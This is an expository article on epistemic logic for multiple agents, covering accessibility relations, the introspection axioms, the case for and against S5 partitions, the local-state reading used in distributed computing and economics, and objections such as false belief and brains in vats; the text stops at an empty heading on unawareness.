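# Multi-agent knowledge without S5: introspection assumptions and the choice of epistemic semantics

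## Knowledge models and the two introspection principles

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Epistemic logicians express claims about what an agent knows in a formal language, specify when those claims are true, and ask which general principles about knowledge hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern field began with G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the possible-worlds interpretation that most later work uses. Philosophers at first mostly considered one agent at a time. But Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that a conversation, a bargaining session or a protocol run by a network of computers involves several agents, and each agent must take into account what the others know, including what they know about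 that agent.

The usual model of knowledge for several agents gives each agent a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into cells. The agent can tell which cell she is in, but not which state in that cell is the actual one. Partitions are easy to work with, and they suit agents whose view of what is possible depends only on the information they hold. They also commit the modeller to two principles about self-knowledge. Under positive introspection, an agent who knows something knows that she knows it. Under negative introspection, an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Crescenzi (2023) notes in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* that economists have objected to negative introspection as too strong, while philosophers, most notably Timothy Williamson, have questioned both principles. Giving up either one changes the logic of individual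 knowledge and can also change what it means for a group to know something.

### Worlds, accessibility and knowing

A possible world is a way things might be, complete at least on the matters under discussion. Let W be the set of worlds. We can treat a proposition p as the set of worlds where it is true.

For each agent a, the model contains an accessibility relation R_a, which links a world w to every world compatible with what a knows at w. These worlds make up a's possibility set at w, written P_a(w). Schwarz, in the *Epistemic Logic* chapter of *Logic 2*, gives the example of a crime with three suspects, the gardener, the butler and the cook. At first, the investigator's possibility set contains worlds with each of the three as culprit. A credible witness then reports that the gardener was out of town, which removes the worlds where the gardener is guilty. The culprit is the butler or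 the cook at every remaining world, so the investigator now knows that one of them did it.

The general rule is the truth clause for knowledge, where K_a p abbreviates "agent a knows that p":

K_a p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v in P_a(w).

In terms of sets, a knows p at w when P_a(w) is a subset of p. The formula ◇_a p is true at w when p is true in at least one world in P_a(w), meaning that p is compatible with what a knows. It is equivalent to ¬K_a ¬p, where ¬ means "not".

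The same clause applies to claims that already contain K_a. K_a K_a p is true at w exactly when K_a p is true at every world v in P_a(w), and K_a p is true at v exactly when p is true throughout P_a(v). Whether an agent knows that she knows p depends on the possibility sets she would have at the worlds she considers possible. The introspection principles therefore concern how P_a(v) compares with P_a(w) when v belongs to P_a(w).

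Economists usually write the same thing with events, which are sets of worlds (or "states", usually written ω). K_a(A) is then the set of states at which a knows the event A, that is, the states ω with P_a(ω) ⊆ A. One can also start from knowledge and recover accessibility. Crescenzi records that the possibility set at ω is the intersection of all the events the agent knows at ω, provided that she always knows the trivial event W and that knowing two events amounts to knowing their conjunction.

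In every model from here on, knowledge is closed under logical consequence, meaning that an agent knows whatever follows from what she knows. K_a is therefore best read as describing the information she has, whether or not she has worked out everything it implies.

### Four conditions on accessibility

The truth clause works with any relation R_a, which need not partition the worlds. Partitions, or something equivalent, come in by default only when the modeller leaves accessibility out and lets "a knows" range over the same set of worlds from every standpoint. That simpler semantics yields the strong logic S5, as an earlier chapter of *Logic 2* points out. Once accessibility can vary from world to world, each principle about knowledge becomes a separate condition on R_a. Four of these principles matter most (the arrow → stands for "if ..., then ...").

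| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R_a | Same condition on possibility sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (factivity) | K_a p → p | reflexive | w is in P_a(w) |
| 4 (positive introspection) | K_a p → K_a K_a p | transitive | if v is in P_a(w), then P_a(v) ⊆ P_a(w) |
| B | p → K_a ◇_a p | symmetric | if v is in P_a(w), then w is in P_a(v) |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬K_a p → K_a ¬K_a p | Euclidean | if v is in P_a(w), then P_a(w) ⊆ P_a(v) |

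Even factivity is an added assumption. Fagin and colleagues describe a father who refuses to think it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does, the actual world is missing from the father's possibility set, and by the truth clause he "knows" something false. Most philosophers would call his attitude belief and keep the word "knowledge" for reflexive relations.

The match between axioms and conditions holds at the level of frames. A frame is a set of worlds together with the accessibility relations, without an assignment of ordinary facts to worlds. An axiom is valid on a frame if it is true at every world however the facts are assigned. Validity has to cover every assignment because, under a particular one, an axiom can be true at every world even though the frame violates the matching condition. For example, suppose there are two worlds, s and t, the agent's possibility set is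 {t} at both, and p is true at both. The relation is not reflexive, since s is missing from the possibility set at s. Yet no instance of T fails, because s and t agree on everything the language can express. If p is instead false at s, the agent there "knows" p although p is false, so T fails.

Axiom 4, K_a p → K_a K_a p, is valid on a frame exactly when R_a is transitive. Suppose R_a is transitive and K_a p is true at w. Take any v in P_a(w) and any u in P_a(v). By transitivity u is in P_a(w), so p is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, K_a p is true at v, and since v was arbitrary, K_a K_a p is true at w. For the converse, suppose transitivity fails, so that for some w, v and u, v is in P_a(w) and u is in P_a(v), but u is not in P_a(w). Let p be true at exactly the worlds in P_a(w). Then a knows p at w but not at v, because u is possible at v and p is false at u. Since v is possible at w,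 a does not know at w that she knows p.

Axiom 5 says that if a does not know p, she knows that she does not know p. It is valid on a frame exactly when R_a is Euclidean. Suppose first that R_a is Euclidean and a does not know p at w. Then p is false at some u in P_a(w). Take any v in P_a(w). Since w is linked to both v and u, v is linked to u, so a does not know p at v either. Hence at w she knows that she does not know p. Conversely, suppose R_a is not Euclidean, so for some w there are u and v in P_a(w) with u not in P_a(v). Let p be true everywhere except at u. Then a does not know p at w, but she does know p at v. Since v is in P_a(w), she does not know at w that she does not know p.

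As the last column of the table shows, if agent a considers world v possible at w, axiom 4 gives P_a(v) ⊆ P_a(w) and axiom 5 gives the reverse inclusion, so the two sets are identical. An agent with both kinds of introspection therefore has the same possibility set at every world she considers possible, so she always knows whether she knows something.

### Why factivity and axiom 5 are enough for a partition

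Factivity and negative introspection together imply everything else in the table. Suppose R_a is reflexive and Euclidean, and there is a link from w to v. Reflexivity gives a link from w to itself, so the Euclidean property gives a link from v back to w. R_a is therefore symmetric. Now suppose there are links from w to v and from v to u. By symmetry v also has a link to w, so the Euclidean property gives a link from w to u. R_a is therefore transitive.

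A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an equivalence relation, and its possibility sets form a partition. Each world w lies in its own set P_a(w) by reflexivity. If P_a(w) and P_a(v) share a world, then w and v are related by symmetry and transitivity. They are therefore related to all the same worlds, so the two sets are equal.

The same result follows directly from the axioms. If p is true, then by T the agent does not know ¬p, so ◇_a p holds, and by 5 she knows this, which gives axiom B. Applying B to K_a p shows that if she knows p, she knows that ◇_a K_a p. The contrapositive of axiom 5 is that ◇_a K_a p implies K_a p. Since she knows this implication too, she knows K_a p, which gives axiom 4.

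Someone can reject negative introspection and keep positive introspection, but as long as knowledge is factive, they cannot reject positive introspection and keep negative introspection. Any counterexample to positive introspection therefore also counts against negative introspection.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief add combinations of these conditions to the closure of knowledge under consequence. Two further axioms, D and .2, appear in the list. Axiom D requires that an agent never believe a contradiction, and corresponds to a serial relation, in which every world has at least one outgoing link. Axiom .2, or convergence, is the formula ◇_a K_a p → K_a ◇_a p, and holds when any two worlds accessible from the same world have an accessible world in common.

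| Logic | Axioms | Accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|
| KT | T | reflexive |
| KTB | T, B | reflexive, symmetric |
| S4 | T, 4 | reflexive, transitive |
| S4.2 | T, 4, .2 | reflexive, transitive, convergent |
| S5 | T, 5 (and hence B and 4) | equivalence relation |
| KD45 (for belief) | D, 4, 5 | serial, transitive, Euclidean |

Fagin and colleagues prove that, for KT, S4, S5 and KD45, the formulas derivable from the axioms are exactly those valid in all models with the corresponding kind of relation. Choosing one of these logics therefore amounts to choosing conditions on R_a.

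A symmetric relation need not be transitive. Suppose three worlds 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, and the agent at each world can rule out only worlds more than one step away. Then P(1) = {1, 2}, P(2) = {1, 2, 3} and P(3) = {2, 3}. The relation is reflexive and symmetric, so this is a KTB model. At world 1 the agent knows that she is not at 3, but she considers world 2 possible, and at world 2 she would not know this. So at world 1 she knows something without knowing that she knows it.

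### Knowledge in groups

In a model with several agents, each agent has her own relation over the same worlds. Combining the relations of a group G's members in three ways gives three notions of group knowledge.

Mutual knowledge of p in G means that every member of G knows p. By the truth clause, this holds at w when p is true at every world in the union of the members' possibility sets at w.

A proposition p is common knowledge when everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. The relation for common knowledge is the transitive closure of the union of the members' relations, which links w to v whenever a chain of members' links leads from w to v. Such a v is called reachable from w. Then p is common knowledge at w when p is true at every world reachable from w, because each further "everyone knows" takes one more step along the chains. Fagin and colleagues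 note that this argument works for arbitrary relations, with or without introspection.

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group could come to know by pooling what they know. If one member knows p, and another knows only that p implies q, then q is distributed knowledge between them even if neither knows q. The standard definition intersects the members' accessibility relations, so a world stays possible for the group only if no member can rule it out.

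An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates mutual, common and distributed knowledge. There are two agents, a and b, and three worlds, with p true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. Agent b cannot tell w1 from w2, and agent a cannot tell w2 from w3. At w1 both agents know p, so p is mutual knowledge. But b does not know that a knows p, because b considers w2 possible, and at w2 a does not know p. Nor is p common knowledge, because a chain of worlds that one agent or the other cannot tell apart leads from w1 through w2 to w3, where p is false. The intersection of the agents' accessibility relations leaves only the actual world, so together they would know which world is actual. The example also shows why a model may need two worlds that agree on every ordinary fact, since a knows p at w1 but not at w2.

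When every relation is an equivalence relation, one can state all this with partitions. Common knowledge corresponds to the finest partition that is at least as coarse as every member's, and distributed knowledge to the coarsest partition that is at least as fine as every member's. Economists call the first partition the meet and the second the join.

### The penny and quarter box

*Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets 2025) uses a coin box example to give a partition model in which the different kinds of group knowledge differ greatly. A closed box holds a penny and a quarter, each showing heads (H) or tails (T). Alice learns which side of the penny is up, Bob learns which side of the quarter is up, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. All of this is common knowledge, except the answer each of them learned. The model has four worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT, with the penny written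 first.

| World | Alice's possibility set | Bob's possibility set | Charles's possibility set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | {HH, HT} | {HH, TH} | {HH, TT} |
| HT | {HH, HT} | {HT, TT} | {HT, TH} |
| TH | {TH, TT} | {HH, TH} | {HT, TH} |
| TT | {TH, TT} | {HT, TT} | {HH, TT} |

Each column divides the four worlds into two cells of two. Suppose both coins show heads. Alice knows that the penny shows heads, and since this holds at both worlds in her cell, she knows that she knows it. She does not know which side the quarter shows, and she knows that she does not know, because she would not know at HT either.

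No agent knows the state of the box, but any two can work it out by pooling what they know, without the third. The actual world is the only one in both of their possibility sets. At HH, for example, HH is the only world that Alice and Bob both consider possible, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The same holds in the other three rows.

Common knowledge among any two or more of the agents, by contrast, is limited to what is true at all four worlds. From HH, Alice's relation leads to HT, Bob's leads from there to TT, and Bob's also leads from HH to TH. Alice's and Bob's relations together therefore reach every world, and so do those of the other two pairs. It is common knowledge that Alice knows how the penny lies, since at every world she knows either that it shows heads or that it shows tails, but not which of the two she knows.

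### A two-state model without negative introspection

Baltag and Smets also describe a version of the box for agents with positive but not negative introspection. At one world Alice does not know that both coins show tails, yet she considers possible a world at which she would know it, and so she is unaware of her own ignorance. The smallest model with this feature has one agent and two states. Crescenzi takes it, with small changes, from the economist John Geanakoplos:

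P(ω1) = {ω1} and P(ω2) = {ω1, ω2}.

At ω1 the agent knows which state is actual. At ω2 she cannot rule out either.

The relation is reflexive, since each state is in its own possibility set. It is transitive because the only link between different states runs from ω2 to ω1, and P(ω1) is a subset of P(ω2). It is not Euclidean, because ω2 has links to both ω1 and ω2 but ω1 has no link to ω2. For the same reason it is not symmetric, and the possibility sets overlap without coinciding, so they do not form a partition. The relation is convergent, because ω1 is accessible from both states. The model therefore satisfies S4.2 as well as S4, and it falls short of S5 only because negative introspection fails.

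The agent knows the event {ω1}, the proposition that the state is ω1, only at ω1, so K({ω1}) = {ω1}. At ω1 she also knows that she knows it. At ω2 she does not know {ω1}, since ω2 is possible there. The event that she does not know {ω1} is therefore {ω2}. She does not know {ω2} at ω2, because her possibility set there also contains ω1. So at ω2 she does not know that she does not know {ω1}.

A story from Fagin and colleagues fits this pattern. Fred's wife has told him that she is off to visit a friend, but he has forgotten and thinks she may have said she was visiting her brother. She quarrelled with her brother last week, so Fred would have remembered if she had mentioned him. Let ω1 be the state in which she named the brother and ω2 the state in which she named the friend. At ω1 Fred would know which state he was in. At ω2, the actual state, he considers both possible. He could work out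 the truth by reflecting that he has no memory of her mentioning the brother, and that he would have one if she had. To do so he must know that he does not know {ω1}, and in the model he does not know this. If he did draw the inference, his possibility set at ω2 would shrink to {ω2} and the model would become a partition. A fully introspective companion who heard everything Fred knows could draw the inference for him. This is a difficulty for the standard definition of distributed knowledge, because intersecting their possibility sets can leave both states open at ω2.

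## What "knows" means in models that yield partitions

Fred's possibility sets fail to form a partition because he overlooks the fact that he has no memory of his wife naming her brother. A modeller who wants partitions can reply that this oversight does not matter, taking "Fred knows p" to mean that Fred's information, including the gaps in his memory, implies p, whether or not he ever draws that conclusion. Both introspection principles follow from this definition, with no assumption about how well agents examine their own minds. Computer scientists and economists mostly use "knows" in this sense.

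Fagin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each, and the third stays face down. A player who holds A considers possible exactly the deals in which he holds A, so his possibility sets divide the six deals into three cells, one for each card he might hold. They point out that an agent's possibility sets form a partition in this way whenever her information determines what she considers possible.

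### Same local state

Designers of computer networks have long described processors as knowing things. They argue, for example, that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its message arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave this use of "knows" a formal definition. They treat a system as the set of its possible runs, each a complete history of one execution. At each moment of a run, every processor has a local history, consisting of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received so far. It also has a view, which may be all of that history or only a part or summary of it. A processor knows p at a given moment of a run if p holds at every moment, in any run, at which the processor has the same view.

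Later work usually speaks of local states instead of views. As Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2000), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain, an agent's local state covers all the information about the system that the agent can access, such as the values of its variables and its record of past messages. A global state consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment. If s_a(g) is agent a's local state in the global state g, then

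g′ is in P_a(g) if and only if s_a(g′) = s_a(g).

Suppose a sender S transmits one message to a receiver R over a line that sometimes drops messages. If the message arrives, R returns an acknowledgement over the same line, and neither process sends anything else. Once anything in transit has had time to arrive, the system is in one of three global states.

| Global state | What happened | S's local state | R's local state |
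|---|---|---|---|
| g0 | the message went missing | no acknowledgement | no message |
| g1 | the message arrived, the acknowledgement went missing | no acknowledgement | message received |
| g2 | both arrived | acknowledgement received | message received |

S has the same local state in g0 and g1, so its cells are {g0, g1} and {g2}. R has the same local state in g1 and g2, so its cells are {g0} and {g1, g2}. Let d be the proposition that the message arrived, which is true at g1 and g2. R knows d at both states, while S knows d only at g2. S does not know d at either g0 or g1, so at g1 it knows that it does not know d.

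None of this depends on the details of the example. Having the same local state for a is always an equivalence relation, because every global state agrees with itself about a's local state, if g agrees with g′ then g′ agrees with g, and if g′ also agrees with g″ then g agrees with g″. The introspection principles also follow, without the process having to inspect itself. Whether a knows p at g depends only on a's local state at g, which is the same at every state a considers possible there. So if a knows p at g, it knows p at all those states, and therefore knows that it knows p. Likewise, if a does not know p, it knows that it does not.

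Forgetting does not break the partition either. Suppose R wipes its memory after acknowledging, so that its local state is blank at all three global states. R then has a single cell, {g0, g1, g2}, so it no longer knows d, and it knows that it does not. Fred remembers what his wife said if she named her brother, but not if she named her friend. His state of mind therefore differs between the two cases. On the local-state reading, if she named her friend, he knows that is whom she is visiting.

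Conversely, any partition model can take this form if the environment's state records which world is actual and each agent's local state is the cell she is in. S5 therefore fits the local-state reading exactly, although particular systems may obey further laws. Lomuscio and colleagues study systems in which every combination of local states occurs, as when no agent yet has information about another's state. With two agents a and b, such systems satisfy the principle that if a considers it possible that b knows p, then b knows that a considers p possible. The message example violates this principle because no global state combines a received acknowledgement with an unreceived message. At g1, S considers it possible that R knows the message went missing, but R cannot rule out g2, where S knows that it arrived.

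The strongest argument for the local-state reading is that it explains what protocols can achieve. Even at g2, where every message arrived, d is not common knowledge, because R cannot tell g2 from g1 and S cannot tell g1 from g0. A further acknowledgement would only lengthen the chain. Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can create common knowledge where delivery is not guaranteed. They use this to explain the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Guaranteeing a joint attack would require common knowledge of the attack, so no protocol can do it.

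### Thermostats and the choice of global states

A definition that mentions only states applies to things without minds. Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge even to wires, and they stress that the designer ascribes it from outside, without supposing that the agent computes anything or could answer questions. The logician Frans Voorbraak calls such a notion "objective knowledge". *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher 2014) reports that Voorbraak applies it to any agent that can process information, including a thermostat or a television receiver. If a thermostat's switch closes only when the room is below 18 degrees, then a thermostat with a closed switch knows that the room is below 18 degrees, and it knows that it knows. This is true as a claim about what the switch's position guarantees, though it would be absurd as a claim about a mind.

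The guarantee depends on which global states the modeller includes. If the model includes a state in which the switch has jammed shut in a warm room, the thermostat no longer knows the room is cold, even when the switch works properly. In the message example, if a fault could make R send an acknowledgement without having received anything, S would have the same local state after a false acknowledgement as after a true one, so it would not know d at g2. S would know less, though its knowledge would still obey S5.

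Some notions of information that don't assume a mind still fail to yield S5. Aucher describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's logic of "being informed", which is KTB, so it has axiom B but lacks positive introspection. The local-state reading yields partitions because it relates two worlds only when the agent's local state is exactly the same in both. If nearly the same state were enough, the relation would still be reflexive and symmetric but might not be transitive, as the example of three worlds in a row showed.

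### Aumann's partitions

In economics, *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann 1976) modelled each person's information as a partition. It used this model to define common knowledge and to prove the agreement theorem, by which people with the same prior cannot have different posteriors that are common knowledge between them. The model assumes that everyone knows the partitions. This is easy to justify in a computer network, where the protocol is taken as given and determines which states each process can tell apart. It is harder to justify for buyers and sellers, because no designer has set their partitions.

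Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology I*, asks why players may take the states and the partitions as given and commonly known, and answers by building the states out of sentences. He starts with a formal language for what the players know, governed by S5, and defines each state as a maximal consistent set of sentences, one to which no sentence can be added without contradiction. For every sentence, such a set contains either the sentence or its negation, so it determines what each player knows, what she knows about the others' knowledge, and so on. A player at state V considers state W possible when everything she knows according to the sentences in V is true in W. The S5 axioms make this an equivalence relation, so the partitions seem to follow from the states.

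A reply, *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999), shows that the sentences do not determine the partitions. Other families of partitions on the same states also agree with every sentence, and there are as many of these families as there are subsets of the continuum. The players' common knowledge of one particular family is therefore still an assumption about the model, meaningful but informal. Aumann's construction also assumes the S5 axioms from the start, so it cannot justify introspection to anyone who doubts it. The justification has to come from what "knows" means, and for economic agents that again means treating knowledge as information.

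### Information an agent has but cannot use

Halpern and Moses do not claim that their meaning of "knows" is the only correct one. They suggest that, for some purposes, one might say a processor knows p only if p appears explicitly in its database. That reading guarantees neither introspection principle, since a database can contain p without containing any entry about its own contents. The local-state reading also does not involve belief, so false belief, a common source of counterexamples to axiom 5, does not produce counterexamples to it here.

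On the local-state reading, a person can also know something they cannot work out. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, give the example of two students in a geometry exam who must say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. The proof needs three facts: the ratio of the sides in a 30-60-90 triangle, the rule that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, and the rule that equal sides lie opposite equal angles. Both students have learned all three and can see the diagram. The first has all three in mind and answers correctly. The second does not think of the exterior-angle rule and gets stuck. Each student's information settles that x is 30 degrees, so on the local-state reading both know it.

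One remedy, proposed by Fagin and Halpern, is to say that an agent explicitly knows p when her information implies p and she is aware of p. Kubono and Tojo object that this still counts the second student as knowing the answer, because the exam question makes her aware of the proposition that x is 30 degrees even though she is unaware of a step she needs to reach it. In their own definition, explicit knowledge must also hold across worlds that differ only in matters the agent is not thinking about. They keep equivalence relations for the underlying information, which they call implicit knowledge, so the case for S5 still applies in their model, but only to implicit knowledge.

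The gap between having information and working out what follows from it matters most when agents must act on what they know. In the muddy children puzzle, a child can announce that she is muddy only if she works it out, and Fagin and colleagues grant that a slow child might fail to do so even with all the information she needs. Anyone predicting what people will do must account for the gap, but a designer proving that no protocol can achieve some goal can ignore it, because no agent, however clever, can act on information it lacks.

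### Information about other players' strategies

Modelling agents as parts of a system does not guarantee both introspection principles. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) studies games in which some players know other players' strategies, their plans for what to do after each possible history of play. The paper represents this with a set I of sequences of agents. If ba is in I, then b knows a's strategy, and if aba is in I, then a knows that b knows a's strategy.

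Their example of why this matters is the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose Alice sees that Bob holds a 1 and Carol a 2, and the 1 must be played before the 2. Alice can tell Carol about her 2 and leave Bob to infer that he must hold the 1. Bob can infer this if he knows Alice's strategy, but Alice can rely on him to do so only if she knows that he knows her strategy.

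A state in the model consists of the players' actual strategies, the set I, and the history of play so far. An agent in one state considers a second state possible when the two states agree on the strategies she is informed about, she cannot tell their histories apart, and the second state's I contains at least everything she knows about who is informed. Each state's history must also fit the strategies she knows in that state. This possibility relation is transitive, so positive introspection holds. Knowledge is factive at states whose history fits the strategies the agent knows, if I is truthful, meaning that whenever a knows that b knows c's strategy, b does know it.

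Negative introspection fails in a small game. Player a can choose an action that leads to p or one that leads to q, and a's strategy is to choose the first. Let I be empty, so that b is not informed of a's strategy and does not know that p will come about. Since {ba} is a superset of the empty set, b considers possible a state in which she is informed of a's strategy and does know that p will come about. So she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. Once informed, she no longer considers the uninformed state possible. This is the two-state model from Geanakoplos again, with "informed" as ω1 and "uninformed" as ω2.

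Negative introspection fails because of the words "at least" in the condition. The relation preserves what b has learned, but not the fact that she has learned nothing more. If the condition instead required the two sets to match exactly in what the agent knows about who is informed, the relation would be symmetric as well as transitive, and negative introspection would return. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that it does return when all strategies are common knowledge, because I then already contains every sequence and cannot grow. A modeller who wants S5 must therefore ensure that an agent's local state records the absence of information as well as its presence. This is automatic for a process with a fixed set of variables, since an empty register differs from a full one, but it is a substantial assumption for a person who has not been told something and has not noticed.

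### The argument from computational convenience

Another reason for choosing S5 is that it is easier to compute with. *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (Halpern and Moses, 1992) compares the logics by the difficulty of their satisfiability problems, which ask whether a given formula is true at some world of some model of the logic. It sorts these problems into three classes, each of which includes the one before. NP contains the problems whose positive answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, PSPACE those that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME those that can be solved in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

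| Logic | One agent | Two or more agents | Two or more agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| KT | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| S4 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

S5 differs from the other two only when there is one agent. In that case a single cell of worlds is enough, and the agent knows the same things at every world in it. If a formula is true at some world in the cell, we can keep that world, plus one world where q is false for each false claim "the agent knows q" inside the formula, and discard the rest. The formula stays true, so a satisfiable formula always has a model with at most one more world than it has knowledge operators.

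This simplicity is lost with a second agent. At g2 in the message example, S knows that R knows d. But S does not know that R knows that S knows that R knows d, because R considers g1 possible, and at g1 S cannot rule out that the message was lost. Although each process has full introspection, the combined operator "S knows that R knows" lacks positive introspection. A formula that alternates between agents can therefore require new worlds at each level of nesting.

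Worst-case complexity gives no reason to prefer S5 to KT or S4 in models where agents reason about one another. Partitions are still easy to draw, and one can read common knowledge directly off the cells, but these are more modest advantages.

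## Whether agents know what they do not know

On the local-state reading, negative introspection (axiom 5) holds because knowledge is information the agent carries, whether or not she has noticed it. Most objections to the axiom concern a sense of "know" closer to the ordinary one, in which a person who knows something also believes it. Some of these objections apply only to agents who fail to reflect on their situation, while others also apply to perfect reasoners.

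### False belief

Aucher describes a university professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday, when it is on Tuesday. Since knowledge is factive, she does not know that it is on Thursday, and by axiom 5 she must know that she does not know this. But she is certain of the day and would say that she knew it. (Aucher states the conclusion for Tuesday, but the example needs Thursday. She may well know that she does not know that the seminar is on Tuesday, since she thinks it isn't.) Any lie or misperception that someone confidently accepts gives a similar case.

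The trouble is general. With a single agent we can drop the subscript on K, and write Bel p for "she believes p". Assume that knowledge implies belief (K p → Bel p) and that her beliefs are consistent, so that she never believes both a proposition and its negation. Now suppose she believes that she knows p, but does not know it. By axiom 5 she knows that she does not know p. Since knowledge implies belief, she believes that she does not know p. But she also believes that she does know it, so her beliefs are inconsistent. Hence

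Bel K p → K p.

If an agent believes she knows something, she does know it, and by factivity it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Voorbraak (1993).

In 1978, Wolfgang Lenzen proposed the further principle that someone who believes p believes that she knows p (Bel p → Bel K p). Together with Bel K p → K p, this gives Bel p → K p. Since knowledge also implies belief, knowledge and belief coincide, and false belief is impossible. Wiebe van der Hoek later showed that this result needs all four assumptions: axiom 5, consistency, the step from knowledge to belief, and Lenzen's principle.

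A defender of axiom 5 therefore has to give up one of the other three. Lenzen's principle is the easiest to drop, because it suits firm conviction better than the kind of belief one has about tomorrow's weather. But dropping it prevents only the collapse. The first result did not use the principle, so the professor still could not wrongly think that she knew the day. Joseph Halpern proposes letting knowledge imply belief only for claims that do not mention knowledge or belief. That blocks the first result too, but the professor now "knows" that she does not know the seminar is on Thursday, while believing that she does know it. This makes sense if knowledge is information she carries, but not in the ordinary sense of the word.

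Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief gives up axiom 5 instead, which allows for her mistake. Let h be the world where the seminar is on Thursday and t the world where it is on Tuesday. At both worlds, her beliefs allow only h. Her knowledge leaves open the worlds in P(h) = {h} at h and P(t) = {h, t} at t. In this model, knowledge implies belief, her beliefs are consistent, and she believes that she knows whatever she believes. At t, she wrongly believes that the seminar is on Thursday. The possibility sets are the same as in Geanakoplos's two-state model, with Thursday as the state in which she knows.

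Axiom 5 still fails if K stands for implicit knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what the agent knows in the ordinary sense. Everything the misled professor knows in the ordinary sense is among her beliefs. If those beliefs are jointly consistent and include the belief that she knows the seminar is on Thursday, nothing she knows can entail that she does not know it. The local-state reading avoids this problem only because it defines knowledge in terms of the agent's state rather than her beliefs.

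A weaker principle avoids the professor's case, because what she fails to know is false. Schwarz's *Logic 2* discusses restricting axiom 5 to true propositions, so that if p is true and an agent does not know it, she knows that she does not know it. Adding this to S4 gives the logic S4.4, which Franz von Kutschera defended in 1976. But the cases that Edmund Gettier used against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief also count against this principle. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and he does not know it, but he has good reason to think that he does.

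### Deceived and undeceived agents

Some objections to axiom 5 need no premise about belief. Schwarz compares the ordinary world, where we know that we have hands, with a world where we are brains in a vat with exactly the same experiences. In the vat we know very little, perhaps only that we are conscious and having certain experiences. All of that is also true in the ordinary world, so the ordinary world is accessible from the vat. The vat is not accessible from the ordinary world, because there we know that we have hands. Accessibility is therefore not symmetric. Factivity and axiom 5 together require symmetry, so if knowledge is factive, axiom 5 fails. The brain in the vat does not know that it has hands, but it cannot rule out the ordinary world, in which it would know this, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

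The argument depends on our knowing that we have hands. A sceptic would say that we cannot rule out being brains in vats either, which restores symmetry and takes away most of our knowledge of the world. Someone who prefers partitions must choose what local states record, as the designer of the thermostat did. If they record only experiences, they are identical in both worlds, so either the model leaves out the vat or nobody in the model knows that she has hands. If they also record whether the hands are there, the two worlds fall into separate cells, and the brain in the vat "knows" that it has none. None of these options describes a person who knows about her hands but could have been deceived.

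Hintikka reached the same asymmetry in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that someone who claims to know p is committed to keeping that attitude whatever further information she receives. Her epistemic alternatives are therefore the situations in which she knows at least as much as she does now. A situation in which she has learned more is an alternative to her present one, but not vice versa, because she knows less in her present one. Hintikka accordingly accepted factivity and positive introspection and rejected axiom 5, which puts him closest to S4. Lenzen (1978) settled on S4.2, which adds convergence to S4 but still lacks negative introspection.

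Hintikka's argument is easier to resist than the brain-in-a-vat argument. It assumes that an agent who has not yet learned something cannot rule out having learned it. An agent who keeps an exact record of what she has learned can rule it out, just as a process can check whether a register is empty. Vincent Hendricks describes axiom 5 as a closed world assumption, on which the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of her own information. This is a reasonable stipulation for the ideal players of game theory. But the brain in the vat could keep perfect records of its experiences and still not discover that it does not know it has hands.

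### What agents fail to notice

Economists came to the question through ordinary lapses of attention. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021), which circulated in 1989, lists ways in which people's information fails to be partitional. People forget, ignore unpleasant news, and often do not notice when nothing happens. Suppose a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. If the rays appear, scientists investigate and discover that the layer is disintegrating. If there are no rays, scientists who never thought to look for them remain unsure whether the layer is intact. This example has the same structure as the earlier two-state model.

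Agents like these could correct themselves if they knew their own possibility sets. Geanakoplos gives a general method, which is to replace P(ω) with the set of all states at which the agent would have the same possibility set as at ω. These sets always form a partition. Lapses of attention are therefore evidence against axiom 5 as a description of people, but not as an ideal.

Hyun Song Shin suggested that if an agent knows exactly what she can deduce from a set of axioms, her knowledge need only satisfy factivity and positive introspection. The resulting logic is S4. To know that she does not know p, she would have to deduce from her axioms that p is not deducible from them, and nothing guarantees that she can, however carefully she reasons.

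### Unawareness

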